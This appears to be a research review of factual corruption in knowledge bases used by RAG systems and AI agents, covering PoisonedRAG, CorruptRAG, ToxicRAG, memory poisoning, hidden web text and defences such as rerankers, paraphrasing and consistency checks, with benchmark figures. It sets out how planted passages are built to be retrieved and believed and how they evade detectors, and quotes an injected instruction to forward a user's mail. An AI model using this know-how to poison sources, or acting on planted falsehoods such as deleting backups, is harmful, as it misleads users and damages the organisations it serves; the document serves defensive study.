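# Detecting plausible factual corruption in knowledge bases that AI agents rely on

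## Knowledge bases, agents and the kinds of factual corruption

A knowledge base is a store of text that an AI system searches for information. It may be a public wiki, a documentation site, a company's files or notes that the system itself saved earlier. Factual corruption is a change or addition that puts a false claim in a knowledge base while the text still reads as normal writing on its subject, with nothing wrong in its spelling, tone or formatting. Attackers do this on purpose, but people also do it by accident. *RAGSTRESS* (Yang, Ma and Du, 2026) lists data-entry mistakes, conflicting document versions, scanning errors and old content that nobody removed.

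Corruption in knowledge bases matters because many AI systems now draw their answers from them. A language model's training data stops at a fixed date and leaves out private documents. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system fetches relevant passages from a knowledge base and the model answers from those passages.

### From a question to an answer

Suppose an employee asks a company's AI assistant how long the company keeps backups of customer records. A wiki page gives the answer as 90 days, except for customers under a legal hold, which requires the company to preserve their data for a court case.

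Before anyone asks a question, the system splits the wiki into passages, each usually a paragraph or a short document. An embedding model then converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. Passages on similar subjects get embeddings that lie close together. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) uses a small embedding model that produces 384 numbers per passage. The system stores the embeddings in an index alongside the text.

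When the question arrives, the same model embeds it too, and the system compares the result with every passage in the index. A common measure is cosine similarity:

sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

Here, q and d are the embeddings of the question and the passage. The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the products, and the double bars mean a list's length as a vector. If embeddings had two numbers instead of 384, a question at (0.6, 0.8) would score 0.96 with a passage at (0.8, 0.6) and 0 with a passage at (−0.8, 0.6).

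The system then takes the highest-scoring passages (five in Yang and colleagues' set-up) and joins them to the question to form what *RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) calls an augmented query. It often adds an instruction to answer only from the passages. The language model reads all this and answers "90 days, unless there is a legal hold."

No step in this procedure tests whether a passage is true. The similarity score measures how closely the subjects match, and a page that gives 9 days is as much about backups as a page that gives 90. Relevance therefore ends up standing in for truth, a weakness that *Trustworthy RAG* (Giri, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) calls the Security-Reliability Gap.

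### What an agent adds

A chatbot gives its answer to a person, who may find a 9-day backup retention period odd and check it. An agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as running commands or sending email, often over many steps that nobody reads one by one. If an agent told to free up disk space reads that backups are kept for 9 days instead of 90, it may delete 81 days of backups that the company meant to keep.

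Agents also save what they read. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) distinguishes short-term memory, which ends with the session, from long-term memory, which is kept in a persistent store. Agents retrieve long-term entries in later sessions without verifying their source. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on such memory, describes this cycle with two formulas. After session t, the store becomes M_t = U(M_{t−1}, τ_t), where τ_t is the session's record and U is whatever procedure extracts and merges the notes. Before session t, the agent receives c_t = ρ(M_{t−1}, x_t), the old notes that the retrieval procedure ρ selects for the new task x_t. A falsehood in the record of session 1 can therefore enter the store, be retrieved at the start of session 2 and influence the record from which the agent writes its next notes.

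This can happen without a break-in. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) points out that an agent can save corrupted input from its tools during regular operation. If someone later corrects the wiki page, the agent's note stays unchanged.

### Kinds of corruption

An in-place edit changes only one detail of an existing document. Fasolino made such edits with simple rules. An entity swap moves the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Madrid, a number swap turns 13,000 miles into 3,000, and a negation says that Barack Obama was never the 44th President. In technical text, the swapped entity may be a software library. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in chatbot answers, such as replacing "pandas" with "numpy" in a line about importing a library. Wrong numbers often look like typing errors. Yang and colleagues turned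 100 into 10 by dropping a digit, and 123 into 132 by transposing two. Each of these edits requires a passage with a suitable detail to change. When Fasolino's number rule had to corrupt three passages at once, it succeeded on all three in only 6% of cases, because most of the passages contained no number it could change.

Removing a qualifier is harder to notice. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a database command that deletes all users whose status is "inactive". Without that condition, the command is still valid but deletes every user. In the backup example, the same edit would cut the words about legal holds without adding any new ones. A qualifier can also be false or too weak. Giri and colleagues tested secure-coding guidance that presents an unsafe practice as acceptable. Many medical facts hold only under certain conditions. *Propagating construction-time knowledge quality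 into medical question answering* (2026) describes software that extracts facts from clinical guidelines and sometimes records advice for one group of patients as a rule for all. This error, which the paper calls conditional generalization, occurs without an attacker.

An injected document is a new text that someone adds to a knowledge base to introduce a falsehood. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example about the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility*, in which Greg Wise played Mr. Willoughby. The planted passage says that earlier cast lists credited Wise, but that newly catalogued studio contracts corrected a labelling error and the role belonged to Hugh Grant, who was also in the film. The true cast list remains in the knowledge base, so a checker can compare the planted passage with it. After an in-place edit, the true version may survive only in the page's history or in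 another document.

Some factual corruption concerns a wholly invented subject, so there was never a true version. In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team published two blog posts and two preprints about "bixonimania", an eye condition they had invented. By April, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, Microsoft's Copilot was describing it as a relatively rare condition and Google's Gemini was attributing it to blue light, although at least one of the papers stated outright that it was made up. A checker that looks for contradictions finds none in a case like this. It can only detect that independent sources are missing, which is also true of a real new discovery.

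Finally, a value can become false without anyone changing it. If the company extends its retention period from 30 days to 90 and forgets to update one page, that page becomes wrong even though every edit to it was honest. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) sorts the errors in medical recommendations written by models, with separate categories for keeping superseded guidance and for mixing old and new guidance. Automatic checkers may be instructed to ignore such errors. In *AutoData* (2026), a system for selecting training text, the prompt for finding factual errors excludes "outdated-but-once-true statements" unless they are clearly wrong today. A model with that instruction would probably pass the forgotten page because it has no information about the company's new rule. The forged Willoughby passage exploits the same uncertainty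 by presenting the truth as out of date.

### Prompt injection, hallucination and poisoned training data

Prompt injection places instructions in text that an assistant reads, such as a web page containing a command to ignore earlier instructions and forward the user's mail. A corrupted passage contains false information but no instructions. Lu and colleagues call their documents declarative misinformation, and treat them as related to prompt injection but distinct from it. Developers can defend against prompt injection by keeping the channel for instructions separate from the channel for data. *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom, 2026) cites a test in which this separation cut the success rate of one type of injection from 96% to zero. The separation does not stop factual corruption, such as a wrong retention period, because the false information arrives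 as data.

An attacker can also use instructions to plant false facts. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) used documents containing instructions that led an assistant to save a false memory about its user, for instance that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a certain address. The saved memory reads like any other fact, even though it came from an instruction.

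A hallucination is a plausible but wrong answer that the model produces by itself. When the knowledge base is corrupted, the model may give a wrong answer without making an error of its own. Giovanny and colleagues draw on a standard distinction between factuality, which is agreement with the world, and faithfulness, which is agreement with the context that the model received. An assistant that reads a corrupted value of 9 days and answers "9 days" is faithful but wrong. Its answer would pass a grounding check, which tests only whether the passages support the answer.

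Poisoned training data changes a model's parameters by changing the text it learns from, while corruption of a knowledge base leaves the model unchanged. Knowledge base corruption can take effect once the system has indexed the altered text, and an editor can undo it without retraining the model. The resulting outputs can still look alike. A chatbot that repeats the story of bixonimania may have learned it in training or just fetched it from the web, and the answer alone does not show which.

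### Who can write to a knowledge base

*DenialRAG* (2026) notes that someone who can insert or modify a document needs no access to the model, its system prompt or the retriever. Corruption could therefore come from any person or program with write access, and many knowledge bases give write access to a large number of both.

Public sources such as Wikipedia and Reddit accept text from almost anyone. Website owners can also publish whatever they like, and AI search tools may pick it up. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain described doing this with a single article on his personal site. The article ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs, citing a South Dakota contest he had invented. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim. A Business Insider reporter then tried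 to displace him with a rival page but failed. Germain thinks this was probably because several other pages already mentioned his claim.

Anyone who edits a private collection as part of their job can falsify it or make mistakes. *DenialRAG* lists enterprise wikis, shared documentation and material imported from third parties, and Arzanipour and colleagues mention a hospital's patient records and the notes of its medical staff. Fasolino describes how an attacker who controls a cache between the retriever and the model can rewrite passages before they reach the prompt, without changing the stored originals.

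Agents also belong on the list, because an agent that saves notes helps write its own knowledge base. It may copy those notes from any of the others on the list.

### Unaltered text and true text

Most of these writers have permission to write, which limits what ordinary file security can do. Its basic tool is the cryptographic hash, a function that turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing even one character changes the fingerprint, so an administrator can record it and recompute it later to check whether the file has been altered. This method detects changes very well. Giovanny and colleagues applied integrity checks to the stored conversation histories of three model families, and for each family the checks caught all 126 alterations with no false alarms.

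But a hash depends only on the bytes of a file. If the page already gave 9 days instead of 90 when the administrator recorded its hash, the check will keep passing. If an authorised editor later changes 90 to 9, the hash changes just as it would for a corrected typo, and the system records the new one. Giovanny and colleagues state as a lemma that integrity is separate from truth. *Fixed-Key Typed Audit Programs for Reinterpretation-Resistant, Post-Seal Claim-Local Auditing* (2026), which deals with sealed records of what an agent did, describes a test in which an alteration that kept enough of the original words passed the audit's content check. It also concludes that cryptographic integrity and adequate meaning are independent properties.

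File integrity means that nobody has altered a file without authority, while semantic integrity means that the contents of the knowledge base are true. Digital signatures prove who approved the bytes, but they secure only file integrity. Format checks can also miss false entries, because a false entry can contain every required field.

### Measuring detection

Tests of meaning often rely on an entailment check, in which a model classifies one text as supporting another, contradicting it or being neutral towards it. Given the sentence "Keep backups for 90 days", the model should label "Delete backups after 9 days" a contradiction and "The backups are in Frankfurt" neutral. Models for this task return a probability for each of the three labels, but these probabilities can be unreliable. Giri and colleagues found that their model gave a contradiction score of about 0.99 both to real contradictions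 and to text that was merely unrelated. Even a perfect entailment check would only compare two texts, so it could not determine which was right.

The same group's experiments illustrate the standard measures. Each run had about 15 samples with a poisoned source document and 85 clean ones. The poisoning included entity swaps, false qualifiers and injected instructions. In one run, with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B writing the answers, the detector flagged 6 samples, all of them poisoned. In another, with Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 35B, it flagged 28, of which 7 were poisoned.

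| Measure | Meaning | Llama run | Qwen run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | share of corrupted items that the detector flags | 6 of 15 (40%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Precision | share of flagged items that are corrupted | 6 of 6 (100%) | 7 of 28 (25%) |
| False positive rate | share of clean items that the detector flags | 0 of 85 (0%) | 21 of 85 (25%) |
| Accuracy | share of all verdicts that are right | 91% | 71% |

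Accuracy is the least useful of these figures. A detector that trusted every document would score 85% and catch nothing.

Precision also depends on how common corruption is, and in most real collections it is presumably much rarer than 15 in 100. If 10 of 10,000 passages are corrupted, a detector with 50% recall and a 1% false positive rate would find 5 of them and raise about 100 false alarms, so fewer than one in twenty of its flags would be correct.

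Attack success rate is the share of targeted questions to which the system gives the attacker's chosen false answer. Lu and colleagues targeted 100 questions in each of three datasets and reached rates between 0.61 and 0.91. They planted one document per question, whereas the earlier attack PoisonedRAG normally planted several.

Some researchers instead count any loss of a correct answer. Fasolino's "fooled rate" is the share of previously correct answers that stop being correct after the corruption, including when the model declines to answer. With three corrupted passages in the prompt, the fooled rate was 72.0%, but only 15.2% of the answers contained a planted value.

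## How planted text reaches an agent's answer

A false passage in a knowledge base has no effect until a system retrieves it and a model bases its answer on it. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) built an attack around these two steps, and most later researchers have extended it or compared their work with it. The attack injects new documents. An attacker who instead edits an existing page doesn't have to arrange the first step, because systems already retrieve that page.

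### The PoisonedRAG attack

The attacker picks a question and the false answer they want the system to give. In the paper's running example, the question is "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" and the false answer is "Tim Cook". The knowledge base holds one true passage stating that Sam Altman has been CEO of OpenAI since 2019 and another stating that Cook became CEO of Apple in 2011.

This attacker can add a few texts to the knowledge base but cannot read the existing ones, and cannot inspect or query the language model. Zou and colleagues consider two levels of knowledge about the retriever, the component that embeds and ranks passages. In the black-box setting, the attacker knows nothing about it. In the white-box setting, the attacker has its parameters, which is realistic when a product uses a public retriever, as Nvidia's ChatRTX does by default. They also cite a conservative estimate that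 an attacker could tamper with 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents.

Suppose the attacker has chosen M questions Q₁, …, Q_M and false answers R₁, …, R_M. Let D be the knowledge base, Γ the set of planted texts, and E(Qᵢ; D ∪ Γ) the k passages that the retriever returns for question Qᵢ once the planted texts are in place. The attacker looks for the Γ that maximises

(1/M) Σᵢ 1[ LLM(Qᵢ, E(Qᵢ; D ∪ Γ)) = Rᵢ ]

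The term 1[…] equals 1 when the model gives the false answer and 0 when it does not, so the whole expression is the attack success rate. An attacker who has neither the knowledge base nor the model cannot optimise it directly. Zou and colleagues therefore replace it with two conditions that each planted text should meet:

- **Retrieval condition:** the text's embedding is close enough to the question's for the text to be among the k passages returned.
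- **Generation condition:** the model gives the false answer when the planted text is the only passage it reads. A text that convinces the model alone will probably also have some pull in the company of other passages.

These conditions can conflict. A copy of the question is the closest possible match to it but contains no answer. A convincing false story may be worded so differently from the question that genuine passages outrank it. The paper's attack therefore joins two pieces of text, one for each condition. In the black-box setting, the piece for retrieval is the question itself. GPT-4 wrote the other piece, a few sentences saying that Cook, renowned for his leadership at Apple, joined OpenAI as its chief executive in 2024.

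### What 97% success means

The main experiment used Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, with a knowledge base of 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages. The system retrieved five passages per question, and Google's PaLM 2 answered from them. Zou and colleagues chose 100 questions and planted five texts for each, or about one planted text for every 5,400 genuine passages. In the black-box setting, the system gave the false answer to 97% of the questions. Attackers who knew the retriever's parameters did no better. With seven other models, including GPT-4, the black-box success rate ranged from 88% to 97%.

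The attack can succeed in a knowledge base of 2.7 million passages because the model receives only five of them for each question. The retriever returned 96% of the planted texts, so nearly all of those five were false. The same attack worked on 95% of the questions when the knowledge base held 21 million Wikipedia passages.

The team also planted each half of the text separately. The table gives the share of planted texts that the retriever returned, then the attack success rate. HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one passage, and MS-MARCO consists of Bing searches.

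| Planted text | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 100% returned, 3% success | 100%, 6% | 100%, 2% |
| False story only | 48% returned, 69% success | 99%, 100% | 36%, 57% |
| Question and false story | 96% returned, 97% success | 100%, 99% | 89%, 91% |

Planted text written only to be retrieved does almost no harm, even when it fills all five retrieval slots. Text written only to persuade works much better because it is already on the subject of the question, as with a false story about OpenAI's chief executive. On Natural Questions, the retriever returned fewer than half of these persuasive texts, yet the attack worked on 69% of the questions, so it did not need to fill all five slots. On HotpotQA, the persuasive texts worked without any added text to help them get retrieved.

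A filter could try to detect planted text by looking for a copied question at the start of a passage. But on some collections, an attacker can leave the question out without making the attack less effective, which leaves a paragraph that is false but otherwise looks ordinary.

Normal monitoring, such as testing the system with a random sample of questions, would be unlikely to reveal the attack either. When Zou and colleagues asked the corrupted system 1,000 questions unrelated to the attack, it retrieved planted texts for 0.3% of them, and none of the answers changed.

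Retrieving more passages dilutes the planted ones, but this weakens the attack only slowly. When the system retrieved 50 passages per question and only about a tenth were false, the attack still succeeded on 41% of the HotpotQA questions.

### The attack on an agent

Zou and colleagues also attacked an agent based on ReAct, a framework in which a model alternates between reasoning, searching and reading what it finds. The attack succeeded on 72% of questions from Natural Questions, 58% from HotpotQA and 52% from MS-MARCO, well below the rates for the simple system. One likely reason is that the agent writes its own search terms, such as "Chicago Fire Season 4", which match a copy of the user's question less closely.

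The agent in this test could only search and answer, so the figures don't measure harmful actions. They also cover one task at a time and don't include saved notes.

### The defences in the original paper

One defence was to paraphrase the user's question before searching, in the hope that text written to match the original wording would no longer be retrieved. For example, "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" might become "Who holds the position of Chief Executive Officer at OpenAI?" GPT-4 wrote five paraphrases of each question. The attack's success rate fell from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions, from 99% to 93% on HotpotQA and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO. A paraphrase keeps the question's meaning, so the embedding changes little, and the retriever still returned 83% of the planted texts on Natural Questions.

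Another defence used perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, which is high for garbled text. The planted texts did not stand out because GPT-4 had written half of each one and the other half was a normal question. Any threshold that caught most of them also flagged a large share of the genuine passages. Removing exact duplicates had no effect because GPT-4 had worded each of the five texts differently.

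### How far the original results still apply

*PoisonedRAG*, first released in February 2024, tested PaLM 2 and GPT-4, which are now outdated. Google has since withdrawn PaLM 2, so nobody can repeat the main experiment exactly.

The questions were also closed-ended, each with one short factual answer. An attack counted as successful if the false answer appeared anywhere in the reply, so a reply that mentioned Tim Cook only to reject him would count. When the researchers read the replies themselves, the attack's success rate on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92% for GPT-4 and rose from 97% to 98% for PaLM 2, so the scoring was adequate for such questions. But people also ask assistants to compare suppliers or explain a procedure, and these experiments do not measure how much a planted falsehood would affect those longer answers.

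*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested PoisonedRAG on newer models in a comparison of 13 attacks. Seven of the attacks are designed to produce a chosen false answer, and the other six to make the system refuse to answer. With OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini answering, black-box PoisonedRAG succeeded on 62% of questions from Natural Questions, down from 97%.

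Much of the apparent drop in success came from weak planted texts, so it is weak evidence that newer models are harder to fool. GPT-4o-mini had written the texts as well as answering the questions, and it often failed to produce one that worked. When GPT-4.1 wrote them, success against the same answering model rose to 84%. Zhang, Xin and colleagues estimated that the Natural Questions run would cost about $10 with GPT-4o-mini and $96 with GPT-4.1, so almost any attacker could already afford the better model, and much stronger ones are available now.

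Small technical choices can determine whether an attack works. Phantom, an attack that tries to trigger refusals, never succeeded on Natural Questions when the retriever compared embeddings by cosine similarity. It succeeded 97% of the time when the retriever used the dot product, which does not correct for vector length. A success rate reported without its set-up is therefore a poor guide to the risk to any particular system.

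The benchmark's most useful finding for people who maintain knowledge bases is that planted text succeeds less often when more passages give the correct answer. For most of the Natural Questions, the original collection supplied only one passage with the right answer among the top five. When Zhang, Xin and colleagues added five correct passages per question, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 62% to 11%, and with 30 added passages it fell to 3%. The test conditions were favorable, because each added passage began with the exact question and so competed with the planted texts on equal terms. Real wikis aren't written that way. Still, the result suggests that facts a knowledge base states only once are the most exposed. Those may be most of the facts in a company wiki, such as how long to keep backups.

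### Attacks with a single document

Planting five texts per question takes more work than planting one and is more likely to be noticed. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that PoisonedRAG works mainly because its planted texts outnumber the passages that support the right answer. For most of the 50 questions they checked from the Natural Questions dataset, fewer than three of the top five passages did so. When they limited black-box PoisonedRAG to one text per question, its success rate on Natural Questions was 52% to 69%, depending on which of four GPT models answered. Their own attack, CorruptRAG, reached 85% to 97% with one text.

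PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG differ in how the planted text treats the true answer. A PoisonedRAG text asserts the falsehood and leaves the model to choose between conflicting passages. A CorruptRAG text presents the true answer as outdated, which gives the model a reason to discount every passage that contains it. Repeating the true answer across many pages then offers less protection, because an outdated answer that had been widely published would also appear on many pages. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues added correct passages to the knowledge base, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 69% to 14%, but CorruptRAG's fell only to about 80%.

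CorruptRAG performed less well on the benchmark. The benchmark's retrieval scores imply that this attack also used about five planted texts per question, yet adding five correct passages cut the success rate of the version written as natural prose from 88% to 50%, and adding thirty cut it to 20%. Adding correct passages evidently helps against this kind of text, though less than against plain assertion.

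Zhang, Chen and colleagues also tried a prompt-injection detector, which asks a language model to spot injected instructions. It caught 95% of texts that contained such instructions but only 10% of the CorruptRAG texts, and it wrongly flagged 20% of clean texts. A flagged text was therefore slightly less likely to be planted than an unflagged one.

Other single-document attacks add more detail to the false story. AuthChain builds a chain of supporting evidence and attributes the claim to an authority. ToxicRAG, the attack behind the forged passage about Mr. Willoughby, adds a claim that several institutions agree with its invented correction. Lu and colleagues report their highest success rates, 86% to 91%, on Natural Questions, with four small open models answering.

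These figures should be discounted heavily. For the Natural Questions test, Lu and colleagues indexed only the 115 to 127 genuine passages relevant to the 100 target questions, out of 2.68 million in the full collection. Planted text competes with very few passages in an index that small, so the test is useful evidence of whether such stories change a model's answer once retrieved, but weak evidence of whether a real retriever would find them. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this restriction. They tested no defences.

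The move to single documents removes one possible clue for a detector, a group of similar texts that all support the same unusual answer. The remaining clue is a lone document that contradicts older ones and is presented as newer, but every honest correction also fits that description.

### Rerankers

Most of these experiments pass the retriever's top results straight to the model. Many commercial systems add a reranker between the retriever and the model. A retriever embeds the question and the passages separately, which is fast but imprecise. A reranker is a second model that reads the question together with each retrieved passage, scores the pair and keeps only the highest-scoring passages.

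In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested two rerankers they had trained only on clean data. They also attached the question to every candidate passage, so that planted passages no longer gained an advantage by containing a copy of it. The table gives attack success rates on Natural Questions, with Meta's Llama 3 8B answering.

| Planted text | No reranker | MiniLM reranker | ELECTRA reranker |
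|---|---|---|---|
| False story only | 37.0% | 27.6% | 30.2% |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 72.6% | 34.8% | 31.6% |
| CorruptRAG, fixed template | 85.8% | 3.0% | 7.0% |
| CorruptRAG, natural prose | 85.0% | 27.2% | 27.4% |

Yang, Liang and colleagues attribute the drop to the rerankers, which process text more closely and detect the awkward join between a pasted question and the text after it. The top row supports a narrower reading, that reranking removed the benefit of the tricks used to get text retrieved but kept most of the benefit of well-written false text. The false story in that row, which had no pasted question, lost only 7 to 9 points. With a reranker in place, PoisonedRAG and the prose version of CorruptRAG did about as well as that story, at roughly 30%. The fixed template, which reads least like a normal passage, almost stopped working.

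Even without an attack, the system in this test answered only 33% of the questions correctly, or 37% with the MiniLM reranker, so the exact figures may not carry over to a better system. The paper also presents a new attack designed to account for rerankers, and reports that it works even with a single planted document.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Confundo*, found much less benefit from reranking. An off-the-shelf reranker reduced the success rate of their own attack from 88% to 78% and had little effect on AuthChain. They explain that the order of the passages hardly changes the model's answer. This suggests that their reranker mostly reordered passages the model would have read anyway, whereas the one in the other experiment determined which passages the model read. A reranker is therefore likely to help only if it can keep some passages from reaching the model.

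### Reworded questions and split documents

Researchers testing attacks in the laboratory usually assume the victim will type exactly the question the attacker expected. Hu and colleagues tested four earlier attacks, including PoisonedRAG and AuthChain, on rephrased questions. Even with the exact wording, success rates were lower than in the original papers, and rephrasing cut them by a further 40% to 50%. AuthChain, the best of the four, had a 54% success rate with the exact wording on a set of questions about Harry Potter.

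This seems to contradict the original paper, in which paraphrasing lowered PoisonedRAG's success on Natural Questions by only 10 points. The number of planted texts does not explain the difference, because Zhang, Chen and colleagues also used one text per question, and paraphrasing reduced PoisonedRAG's success only from 69% to 65%. A more likely cause is how the text is prepared for indexing. In both tests with small drops, each planted text entered the knowledge base whole, as its own passage. Hu and colleagues placed it inside a longer, harmless document, which the system then split into passages of 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words. A split can separate the copied question from the false claim, so the passage with the claim becomes harder to find and the one that is easy to find no longer contains it. Rewording the question then weakens any remaining match.

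Attacks also became less effective when Zhang, Xin and colleagues ran their benchmark on a system that uses the preceding dialogue to rewrite each question before searching. They attribute this to the rewriting. Attacks were also less effective against FLARE, a design that searches only when the model seems to need outside information.

The older attacks would therefore succeed less often against a working product than their reported rates suggest. But an attacker can plan for reworded questions and split documents. Hu and colleagues trained a small language model to write planted texts that remain effective under both conditions. Their attack used one text of about 31 words per question and succeeded on 88% of the Harry Potter questions. Rewording by users reduced its success by only 7%. When the system paraphrased both the question and the retrieved passages, the attack still succeeded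 73% of the time. Its success rate stayed between 86% and 92% across several answering models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Testing a knowledge base with only the older attacks could easily make it seem safer than it is.

### Planted falsehoods on the open web

Researchers in the laboratory put their texts straight into the index, but a false page on the open web first has to show up in search results. Thomas Germain's hot dog article did so without any of the techniques above, probably because almost nobody else had written on the subject. For the same reason, the model had no true passage to compare it with. The invented eye condition bixonimania had the same advantage.

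If Germain is right that other pages repeating the claim kept the rival reporter's page out, the hot dog story resembles the benchmark's result on repetition, except that here the repeated claim was false. Extra passages protect whichever answer they support, true or false, so a planted claim may become harder to dislodge as other sites repeat it.

Neither case gives a success rate, because people write about the planted stories that worked and seldom about those that no AI system picked up. In both cases, anyone who visited the pages could read the planted text, but Hu and colleagues demonstrated a version that visitors would not see. They made a home page for a fictitious academic and added false text that was in the page's code but invisible in a browser. Their aim was defensive, to let website owners spoil content that others copy without permission. A system that had copied the page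 could answer 40 questions about the academic correctly before the change and two afterwards.

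## Whether the answering model notices a false document

The model that writes the answer may also catch a false passage. During training, language models learn many facts, which researchers call parametric knowledge because the model's parameters encode them. If a page puts the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, almost any model was trained on many texts that put it in Paris. This check adds no extra step, since the model reads every retrieved passage anyway.

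### Trained knowledge against the document

Yang, Ma and Du describe the model's answer a to a question q as

a = f( p_θ(a | q), D_q )

Here, p_θ(a | q) is the probability that the model, with parameters θ, would give each possible answer without any documents. D_q is the set of retrieved passages, and f is the way the model learned in training to combine the two. Nobody programs f, so researchers study it by changing the passages and recording how the answers change.

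A model that always trusted its training over retrieved documents would reject every planted falsehood, but it would also make retrieval pointless. A test that used only false documents would give that model a perfect score. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) measured both how often models accept false documents and how often they reject correct ones, using 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, Olympic records and recent news. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 9% of the news questions correctly without documents and 97% with the right article.

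Wu and colleagues altered the answer in each document by different amounts. They multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, and changed a name like Bob Green to Rob Greene or, at the most extreme, Blob Lawnface. They then looked at cases where only one of the two was right, the document or the answer the model gave without it. When the document was false, GPT-4o kept its own correct answer 33% of the time and Claude Opus 59%. When the document was true, both models wrongly kept their own answer about 4% of the time.

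A system could flag a document whenever the model keeps its own answer over the document's. With Claude Opus, recall would be 59% and the false positive rate 4%. If the model's own answer differed from the document's on 1,000 questions, and the document was wrong on 10 of them, the system would raise about 6 correct flags and 42 false ones, so only one flag in eight would point to a false document.

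Large errors were easier to catch than small ones. One document correctly gave the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation as 30 mg. Without the document, GPT-4o answered 20 mg. When Wu and colleagues changed the document's figure to 45 mg, the model answered 45 mg, but when they changed it to 300 mg, the model went back to 20 mg, which was also wrong.

Models also followed documents less often when they were more confident in their own answer. Wu and colleagues used this in a simple correction. The system asks the model the question with and without the document, then scores each answer by the average probability the model gave its words. Answers copied from a document nearly always score high, so the system ranks the score of the answer given with the document against other scores from answers given with documents, and ranks the other score against those from answers given without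 them. It keeps the answer with the higher rank. For GPT-4o, this cut the rate of wrongly following the document by about two thirds and raised accuracy from 62% to 75%, but it also quadrupled the rate of wrongly ignoring a true document. The method requires word probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide.

### The effect of instructions

Models newer than those in *ClashEval* can be just as likely to accept false information. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put a false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film, before each of 450 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the false answer 98% to 99% of the time. The models couldn't answer all the questions correctly unaided, and GPT-5.5 got only 62% right. But even when the prompt reminded GPT-5.5 of its earlier answer, it switched to the false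 one on 98% of the questions it had answered correctly.

GPT-5.5 kept its earlier answer more often when that answer appeared as its own turn in the conversation and the next message stated that a new source disagreed. Even then, it changed its answer on 71% of well-known facts and 95% of obscure ones.

The wording of the instruction mattered far more. When Jeripity Venkata told the models to answer only from the document, all of them followed the document essentially every time. When he warned that it might contain errors and told them to use their own knowledge, GPT-5.5 followed it 6% of the time, Claude 8% and Gemini 12%. Two open-weight models, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3, still followed it 51% and 71% of the time.

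These low figures don't show that the models can tell a false document from a true one. Every document in the test was false, so a model that ignored all of them scored perfectly. An assistant with the same instruction might also disregard a correct company policy.

The opposite instruction, to answer only from the retrieved text, is common in RAG systems and can stop the model from making this check at all. In Fasolino's experiments, the small Llama model was right in 83.7% of runs when it had no passages and could use its own knowledge. When it was told to use only the retrieved text and given three true but irrelevant passages, it declined to answer in all 147 runs. It didn't use facts it could recall, so it probably didn't check corrupted passages against them either.

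Refusals are an unreliable warning of corruption. An earlier version of Fasolino's paper suggested them as an easy one because they become more common as more passages are false, but a model can also refuse because the search returned irrelevant passages. And in 57.6% of the answers that repeated a planted value, the model also said that the context was insufficient, so a refusal doesn't mean the model rejected the falsehood.

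### RAGSTRESS

*RAGSTRESS*, released in October 2026, tests several kinds of corruption under the same conditions. Yang, Ma and Du started with MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice exam questions in 57 academic subjects. Claude 3 Haiku turned each question into a short reference article that states the right option. It then wrote 12 corrupted versions of each article, covering four types of corruption at three levels of severity, which brought the knowledge base to 182,546 documents. The four types are:

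- **Factual corruption:** the article names a wrong option as the right one.
- **Contradiction:** the article keeps the right option but adds a statement that a different one is correct.
- **Numeric typo:** a number in the answer is wrong, but the article still gives the letter of the right option.
- **Relevance poisoning:** the article gains two or three off-topic sentences, and its answer stays intact.

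Five models answered 700 questions under 15 conditions, giving 52,500 answers. In each of the 12 corrupted conditions, a filter limited the retriever to documents with one type and severity of corruption, so the models never saw the clean version of the same article. The prompt contained no warning about errors and no instruction to trust the text. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the three severities. Guessing would score 25%.

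| Condition | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 78.6 | 86.7 | 77.1 | 83.1 | 42.3 |
| Clean documents | 99.7 | 99.4 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 98.6 |
| Factual corruption | 74.7 | 52.2 | 50.4 | 29.9 | 27.2 |
| Contradiction | 89.2 | 51.0 | 65.0 | 42.1 | 31.7 |
| Numeric typo | 96.2 | 92.2 | 95.2 | 92.5 | 88.6 |
| Relevance poisoning | 99.3 | 98.2 | 98.9 | 99.0 | 94.0 |
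| All versions mixed | 95.0 | 82.4 | 91.3 | 81.6 | 74.7 |

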